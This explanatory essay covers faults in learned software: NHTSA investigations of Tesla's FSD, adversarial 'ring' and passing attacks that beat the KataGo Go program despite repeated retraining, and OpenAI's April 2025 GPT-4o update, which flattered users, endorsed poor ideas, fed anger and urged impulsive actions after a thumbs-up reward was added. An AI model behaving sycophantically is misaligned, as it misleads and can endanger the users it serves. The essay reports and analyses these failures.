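In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common reports were of cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Some cars had gone straight from turn-only lanes, as in the 2023 recall, so this kind of fault seems to have persisted after Tesla replaced code with a neural network. But the investigation also covers the older versions, so some incidents may not involve the learned driver.

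Some of the cars apparently stopped completely at the red light and then drove into the intersection. With the older design, an engineer could have checked whether a network had misread the light or the C++ had responded wrongly to a correct reading. An end-to-end network need not separate reading the light from responding to it. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain, for each crash, what the system perceived, how it planned to move, and the mechanism of the failure. NHTSA also asked how much Tesla expected each update to reduce violations and how much they fell afterward.

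Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action to address the problem there, but did not say what Tesla had done. Tesla may have retrained the network on clips of the intersection, or it may have corrected a map. A fault that recurs in one place is easy to test for, and the repair suggests that Tesla can act on a known failure. It does not show whether Tesla's cars now do better at similar intersections elsewhere.

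Answering it takes many miles. If a fault occurs r times per mile on average, the chance of driving n miles without seeing it is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when

n ≈ 3 / r

For a fault that occurs once in a million miles, Tesla would therefore need about three million miles without the fault to be 95% confident that the new version has a lower rate. That is too far for any test track but easy for the fleet. According to a Tesla post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or three million in 21 minutes. The test would take longer than that, because people drive many of those miles themselves.

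The calculation also assumes that Tesla recognizes the fault every time it occurs. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) casts doubt on this even for crashes. Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes some relevant crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

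### Glare, fog and shadows

That second investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla added a system that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

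More training examples can teach a network to recognize glare, but not to recover a vehicle that glare has erased from the image. To fix that, Tesla has to change the network's input. Tesla announced in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. In its letter of 2 July, the agency treated the dataset much as Karpathy's comparison suggests, as source code to inspect. It asked how many examples Tesla used to train and test two versions of the detection system, how many showed fog, glare or dust, and when the company changed the collection. It also asked for ten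 randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers a warning, which show what Tesla meant the detector to learn. NHTSA also requested the number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases to find out what the detector actually learned.

False alarms matter because of an earlier problem that drivers called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes cars that suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on open highways, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by February 2022. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

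This is the best official evidence that Tesla can make such a fault much rarer, though it predates version 12 and NHTSA doesn't specify how much the updates relied on retraining. Complaints also tended to come in when the subject was in the news, so part of the decline may be due to fading attention. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

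Phantom braking and the visibility crashes are opposite errors. In phantom braking, the car reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, such as a shadow. In the visibility crashes, it may fail to detect a real obstacle as it drives into glare at full speed. If Tesla makes the system slower to react, it will reduce the first error and may increase the second. In its July letter, NHTSA asks about this trade-off for every update meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility, whether Tesla changed a threshold, added data or improved labels. NHTSA also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a word it found frequently in the company's internal documents, so Tesla evidently checks whether new versions have become worse at something.

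### Better than the old code?

Karpathy thought Autopilot improved as neural networks replaced hand-written code, and Tesla kept extending the approach after he left. The public data fit this view but are weak evidence for it. Fortune cites data from volunteers showing that cars drove 40 miles in cities between critical driver interventions, up from 21 in earlier versions. A neural network did the city driving in both cases, so the figures show that the network improved but not that it drove better than the hand-written code.

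The highway figures come closer to a comparison of hand-written rules with the network. They had risen steeply, but some earlier versions in the data still used hand-written rules outside cities. When observers left those versions out, the rise was more gradual, which suggests that the rules had done worse than the network. This evidence is weak because it comes from volunteers with different cars.

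An owner who supervises the car may reasonably prefer fewer faults to faults that engineers can explain. Without an explanation, a regulator has more trouble telling whether a repair has worked, and outsiders have even less information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes federal records that list one of the two systems as engaged in each crash. The records do not establish that the software caused the crashes, and redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

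On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial driverless service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. A month later, the agency took up a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis, which include Model Y cars as well as Cybercabs, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents and no crashes.

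| Subject | Cars covered | Step taken by NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking | 695,000 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Traffic violations | 2,882,566 | Questions to Tesla, December 2025 |
| Poor visibility | 3,203,754 | Upgraded, March 2026; more questions, July 2026 |
| Cybercab certification | about 1,000 | Audit opened, September 2026 |
| Speeding in school zones | about 1,000 | Petition under review, October 2026 |

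NHTSA also closed an investigation of Smart Summon, which lets owners use a phone to move their car around a parking lot. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) attributes the decision to the small number of incidents and their low severity.

The estimate of 1,000 driverless cars may exceed the number in service. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, notes that in June volunteers had counted only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston. He suspects that NHTSA counted every car Tesla had registered for the service. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether the petition justifies a formal investigation.

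A speed limit is one of the easiest driving rules to write in code. If the petition is right, Tesla could add hand-written code that caps the speed the network can set. The cap would work only where the car has data showing that it is in a school zone and that the lower limit is in force. If that data has to come from a sign or a flashing light, a trained network is again needed to recognize the sign or light.

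## Superhuman Go programs and a weakness that more examples did not remove

The developer of a Go program can set up any position and play from there, while Tesla has to wait for its customers' cars to run into a rare situation. Faults in a Go program should therefore be easy to fix by adding examples, as Karpathy's essay recommended. The essay also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a success for Software 2.0. Outsiders can check how well such fixes work on KataGo, a free program that David Wu built using a similar method.

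### A program that makes its own examples

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If the opponent fills all of them, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

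KataGo's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with each player's chance of winning. Ordinary code uses these outputs to search ahead. It tries promising moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the network plays better with search than alone, so the search results can serve as training examples. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 20%, but 700 of the search's 1,000 visits go to B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B toward 70%. After the game, its positions also become examples for predicting the winner. The improved network plays new games against itself, and the process repeats.

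People write the rules, the search and the training code, and they choose the architecture. Computers do the rest, and nobody has to label anything. Wu usually spends one or two hours a week on KataGo, although the busiest early weeks took 30 or 40 hours on top of a full-time job. By April 2026, according to KataGo's website, 1,385 volunteers had contributed more than 93 million training games.

The goal is also unusually clear, because winning is all we want from a Go program. The loss function for Google's translator, by contrast, did not require a translation to be complete. If KataGo has a fault, we should therefore look for it in the examples or the network. One likely place is in positions that rarely come up when KataGo plays itself.

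### Rings of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

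The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, because it plays badly apart from one trick. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, which players call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could often save the ring if it reacted in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. An amateur would see much earlier that the ring was in danger.

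People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Human players have since used the trick against other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, so KataGo is not the only program with this weakness.

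### Counting around a ring

Wu suggested that the fault comes from how the network counts liberties. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its steps updated each point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbors. To count the liberties of a long group, the network had to pass partial counts from stone to stone.

In a row of four stones, each with one liberty of its own, the stone at the east end passes a count of 1 to its neighbor, which adds its own liberty and passes on 2. The third stone receives 2 from the east and 1 from the west, adds its own, and gets the right total of 4. This method works for any group that doesn't form a loop, even if it branches.

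If 12 such stones form a ring, a count going one way around it never reaches an end. After 12 steps it is back where it started and begins counting the same liberties again. After 24 steps it has reached 24, though the group has only 12 liberties. A network that counts like this would rate the ring as much safer than it is.

Wu supported this idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared. He also estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. A counting method that fails on them therefore adds very little to the network's training error, and a correct method is harder to learn. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the reason.

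Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the fault inside the network by comparing its internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed a ring in one of them. The values were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results narrow down where the fault is, but they don't show what the network calculates there, and nobody repaired KataGo by editing the weights there.

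In the Go Magic interview, Wu mentions another shortcut that fails on rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that both look false by this test. Wu says this also confuses people at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

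### Blocking one attack after another

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The network still learned from its own play, but it now had to play out fights over rings. By May 2023, it beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to the project's page *Early adversarial training*.

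Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network. The attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still relied on rings, but now made them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table shows how often an attacker trained against each version won, and it includes the two results from Wang and colleagues.

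| KataGo version or other program | Repair | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Some games started with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | More games started with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | Games against successive attackers | 512 | 81% |
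| Vision transformer | Different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

By the end of 2023, Go players online had found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu had added them to the starting positions. The share of games that began from these positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. The December network had more than twice as much of this training as the May one, but a newly trained attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the same attacker won 27% at 65,536 visits.

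Wu added positions from the new attacks in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, and it won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. Its rings were larger and more oblong than those of the first attack.

They also found a different weakness in the December network. KataGo would let the attacker capture two stones, apparently evaluating the position as if it could capture one in return. But that capture would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. Meanwhile, one of the attacker's dead groups had come back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, although more search protected KataGo better against it than against the ring attacks. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids, but the network failed to use that information.

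Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair, alternating attack and defense for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defending network until it reliably beat the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the improved defender. With enough search, the defender also usually beat all the earlier attackers.

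The final defender still lost to attackers it had not trained against. The last attacker of the series won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained another attacker from an early version that did not yet use rings, without access to the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's training compute, this attacker rediscovered a form of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the network learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

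A different architecture might help if convolution caused the miscounting. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single step. It learned from its own games and, by their estimate, reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

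That result suggests that convolution is not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always plays an opponent with the same habits may rarely explore unusual positions. Wu's point about the rarity of rings would also apply to a transformer.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more favorable result from changing the architecture. They trained a convolutional network and a mixed network with some transformer layers on the same million human games. In a test using 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which was the step that revealed the weakness in each of the other repairs.

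### One rule about passing

Before Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack, their first attacker found a much simpler weakness. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The scoring rules used in these games count an empty area for a player only if no enemy stones border it. Human players would normally agree to remove a few hopeless stones before counting, but these rules leave them on the board.

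The attacker claimed one corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the attacker passed too, and KataGo scored nothing for most of its area. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

The researchers closed this gap with a hand-written rule. KataGo could pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory the opponent could not take even if KataGo kept passing. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. When Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against this version, the new attacker learned to use rings, and they checked that none of its wins came from the passing trick. The rule may have made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play, since the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

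The rule covers every case because every version of the trick requires KataGo to pass too early, and the rule blocks that pass, regardless of how large the attacker's corner is or where the stray stones lie. Code can also check the condition exactly on any board, including boards that nobody considered when writing the rule.

Training on ring positions gives no such guarantee. An example with a ring in the corner may not determine how KataGo plays when the ring is on the side, just as adding 4→16 to the squaring example did not determine the output at 5.

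A programmer could easily write code that counts liberties correctly. The code marks one stone, then keeps marking any unmarked stone of the same color that touches a marked one. It counts each empty point beside a marked stone once. On the ring of 12 stones, it stops after marking all 12 and gives the right count. It works equally well on groups of any other shape.

But a correct count doesn't determine who wins a fight. Wu lists other factors, such as the sizes of the eyes, whether the two sides share liberties, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. If there were ten such factors with only three possibilities each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, kinds of fight. In April 2026 KataGo played about 314,000 games a week, and 0.08% of those is roughly 250 games. Each game contains many positions, but those positions could hardly cover every combination. Nobody has a short rule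 for all of these fights either, and forbidding KataGo to make rings would rule out many good moves.

The comparison is therefore partly unfair to training. Passing too early is a fault in a single move, and code can work out when that move is safe. Some other faults, such as misreading ladders, fall between passing and rings. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Go networks have trouble following ladders, but the moves are mostly forced, so ordinary code can read them out. KataGo has hand-written code that marks the stones a ladder could capture and gives the network those marks as an input.

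Examples have also fixed a narrower weakness. The "flying dagger" is a complicated corner opening that older programs misplayed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the web page of the ring-attack project, explains that KataGo trained on specially constructed positions to fix this. The vision transformer trained without those positions, and it appeared to have the weakness again when a professional played the pattern against it. Wu also had KataGo play itself from a famous problem from the early 1700s that ordinary Go programs badly misjudged. After about half a week, it began to find moves that he had not seen in human analyses. In both cases, the examples could concentrate on a small part of the game.

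Hand-written rules also need repairs. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), show that the developers added another such rule in April 2025. It makes the search examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game. In June, the developers fixed faulty search behavior that some of the passing options had caused. They could do this by changing code, without training a new network.

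### What the repairs achieved

Adding examples did make KataGo harder to beat. Each repair blocked the attack it targeted, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. The attacker that won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and its progress had leveled off. The first attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired network.

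But the protection was weak at lower settings. At 256 visits, the same attacker won more than 60% of games against the final defender after about 500 days of training on one graphics processor. This was less training than the original attacker had needed to beat the unrepaired network.

Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may protect it fully. Finding enough attacks takes a lot of computation, so they suggest more efficient ways to generate them, or training against many different opponents instead of one. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an attacker is trying to exploit it. In these experiments, the attackers always trained against a fixed network, which could not adapt when it kept losing in the same way.

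The remaining weakness matters little to a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but an online tournament with prizes would give opponents a reason to look for it. People had played against KataGo and analyzed games with it since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the rings before the attacker did. Large rings are rare in professional games, and it makes the news when one decides a game.

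Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because there can always be some combination of ring, eyes and liberties that the network gets wrong.

KataGo has meanwhile become stronger in general. The project announced strong new networks on its website in March and April 2026 and released transformer-based networks that summer. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes players' games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention rings.

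Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against attackers trained to beat them. KataGo's public strength ratings can't replace such a test, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and networks that share a weakness will seldom exploit it.

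## A chatbot that began to flatter after its reward was changed

KataGo is trained to win, and the rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule exists for a chatbot's answers. Its developers therefore combine several imperfect scores into one reward and adjust the mixture between versions. If training compiles a program, the reward is part of the source code. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward in a way that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

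### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes a new version of a model for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes a pretrained network on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and whether users like the answer. The company decides how much each signal counts.

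Before an update, the developers often test many small changes separately, then test them together in one model. The April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The idea was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Warden had predicted in 2017 that users would play a much more direct role in building software by supplying examples of what they wanted. ChatGPT's users were now doing this when they rated its answers, although someone who gives a pleasant answer a thumbs-up isn't really deciding how the chatbot should treat everyone else.

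The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called HH. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

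OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone started a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy after finding that it validated users with over-the-top language. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted good figures over a few people's impressions.

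The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found more worrying behavior, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce this behavior. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

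In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found this "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, of 2 May. In a blog post with the same title (Willison, 2025), he compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

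### How a small weight changes the winner

An invented example shows how such an edit works. Suppose each answer gets one score for quality and another for how much users approve of it, and the reward is

reward = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is zero, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If w is 0.5, the honest answer gets 1.00 and the flattering one 1.05. The winner changes at w = 0.4, where both get 0.96. Nobody has told the model to flatter, and the quality score still favors honesty as much as before.

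Training does not simply pick the winner, though. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a standard idealization in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(β × reward)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards.

Suppose the model starts by giving the flattering answer 30% of the time, and β is 10. With no weight on approval, training cuts that rate to about 5%. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer has a reward advantage of 0.05, and the rate rises to 41%. If β is 50, the same advantage raises it to 84%. A model that starts at 1% is safer, because its rate reaches only 1.6% when β is 10.

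Shapira and colleagues prove that a habit becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(β × reward) among the answers the model already gives. They also show that the direction of change can reverse as β grows, because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others. Developers who test a new reward in a short training run could therefore see flattery decline, then see it increase in the full run.

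The reward is often a trained program too. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which they will prefer. If people tend to prefer agreement even when the user is mistaken, the second network learns this preference and passes it on to the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues found this preference for agreement on many of the prompts they tested, and it predicted whether the model became more sycophantic.

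They propose penalizing answers that agree with a user's false belief, just enough to keep such answers from becoming more common. In the example, subtracting 0.05 from the flattering answer's score would be enough, because both answers would then score 1.00 and the flattering one would stay at 30%. But developers can penalize this behavior only if they already suspect it and have some way to recognize it in millions of answers.

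OpenAI believed that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, one change could give approval a weight of 0.3 while another lowers the weight on quality from 1 to 0.7.

| Version | Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| First change only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
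| Second change only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, so a developer who tested them separately would approve both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten changes have 1,024 combinations and each would need its own training run. OpenAI did test the final combination, but not for flattery.

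### A credit card or a single loan

Ten years before this update, engineers at Google had warned about changes that affect one another in this way. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that learned systems are quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. Technical debt is a programmers' term for the extra work a team creates when it takes a shortcut to move fast and so makes every later change harder. They thought learned systems were especially prone to it, since these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code as well as some of their own.

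One of these is entanglement. Programmers normally divide software into parts with clear boundaries so they can change one part without affecting the others. A trained model mixes all its inputs. If the values of one input change, or developers add or remove an input, training may give all the others different weights. Changing the choice of data or the training settings may have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

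Their other main concern was dependence on data. If a programmer deletes a function that another part of the program needs, the compiler or a related tool reports an error. Few such tools exist for data. Suppose a model that predicts heating demand uses a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Training compensates for the error, so the predictions get worse when somebody repairs the thermometer.

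Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbers but keeps the old ones in its data for a while. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses an input it depends on. A team can protect itself by freezing a copy of its input data until someone has checked the new version, but then it has to maintain several copies, some of which go out of date.

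Warden knew this argument from an earlier paper that called machine learning the high-interest credit card of technical debt. He thought the trouble came from embedding models deep in stacks of other software, and that teams were increasingly solving it by replacing the whole stack with one model. He compared this to consolidating debts into a single loan with lower payments. He saw no real loss of control, because nobody fully understood the old systems either.

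A failure in conventional software gives him some support. Sculley and colleagues themselves mention the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of leftover experimental code.

Four months later, however, Warden (2018) wrote in *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Crisis* that the field was "still back in the dark ages" at tracking changes and rebuilding models. At a friend's startup, even the person who had made a model sometimes could not train it again with similar results, and Warden admitted to the same problem in his own work. He also describes a researcher who publishes her code and trained weights, although quite different code may have produced those weights. In a passage quoted in Curated SQL's *Reproducibility And ML Projects*, he warned that if a company can't rebuild a model it relies on, its technical debt is closer to a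 loan shark's than a credit card's.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI could restore the earlier model in April 2025 without rebuilding anything, because it still had the old weights. It only had to load another file, and nobody needed to know what was wrong with the new one. This is a real advantage of using one model, Warden's "single loan". A company that had built its chatbot from dozens of connected modules might have had to work out which of them to restore together. But a bad update to a single model also affects everything at once, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

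The rollback fully restored the previous program, which also flattered users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that program was a late-March version that staff called GG, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

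The flattery was entangled with the model's other behavior, so OpenAI could only choose between whole models, each with its own mix of abilities and tone, until it trained a new one. When regulators objected to Tesla's rolling stop, by contrast, the company could switch off that function without changing the rest of its driving software.

Leaving some flattery in place may have had serious consequences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The reporters do not establish how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

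Finding the cause took more work than the rollback. Teams examined what had gone into HH and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious, saying its early assessment was that each of the changes may have played a part. It did not report running the direct test, which would have been to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether it still flattered. With ordinary code, a programmer can often undo one change, rebuild the program in minutes and try again.

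On this evidence, Sculley and colleagues were right that it is hard to predict what several changes will do together, and that finding out afterward can be harmful. Warden was right that a single model can be easy to manage in an emergency. His claim that there is no real loss of control is harder to defend, since OpenAI's developers knew every change they had made and still could not predict their combined effect.

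OpenAI's lasting repair was to change the reward again. When training its next major model, GPT-5, it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o averaged 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version averaged 0.052, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for people with free accounts and 75% less common for paying ones. However, a scoring method can miss some kinds of flattery, and a model trained on its scores might keep those.

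OpenAI kept GPT-4o itself available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

Some users disliked the repair because they found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "quirky".

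### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger fault that one of these personalities led to, in which the company's models began habitually mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. A single mention did no harm, and the increase did not look alarming at first.

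With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent, and OpenAI found that they clustered in answers from a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or roughly 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. It was instructed to use playful language, which explained part of the habit.

To find the rest of the explanation, researchers compared the model's answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. Nobody had decided to reward goblins, but they scored well as a sign of playfulness, much as flattery scores well as a sign of a satisfied user.

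The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. The reward made goblins more common in those answers, and training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins even without the Nerdy instructions. Sculley and colleagues had warned about feedback loops in which a model influences its own future training data.

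This made the habit hard to remove. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, deleted the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many references to goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. For Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the developers resorted to a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

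In terms of Karpathy's comparison, the developers had deleted the faulty line from the source code, but an earlier version of the compiled program had already written copies of the fault into the dataset. Restoring older weights would not have helped much either, because the next model would have learned the habit again from the data. The developers found the habit by comparing the model's answers, without having to interpret its weights.

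### Replaying old conversations

After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a launch even when other metrics are good, and to announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. By August 2026 it was publishing safety evaluations for an incremental update, in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, a model now has to pass an alignment evaluation before even the company's own staff can use it.

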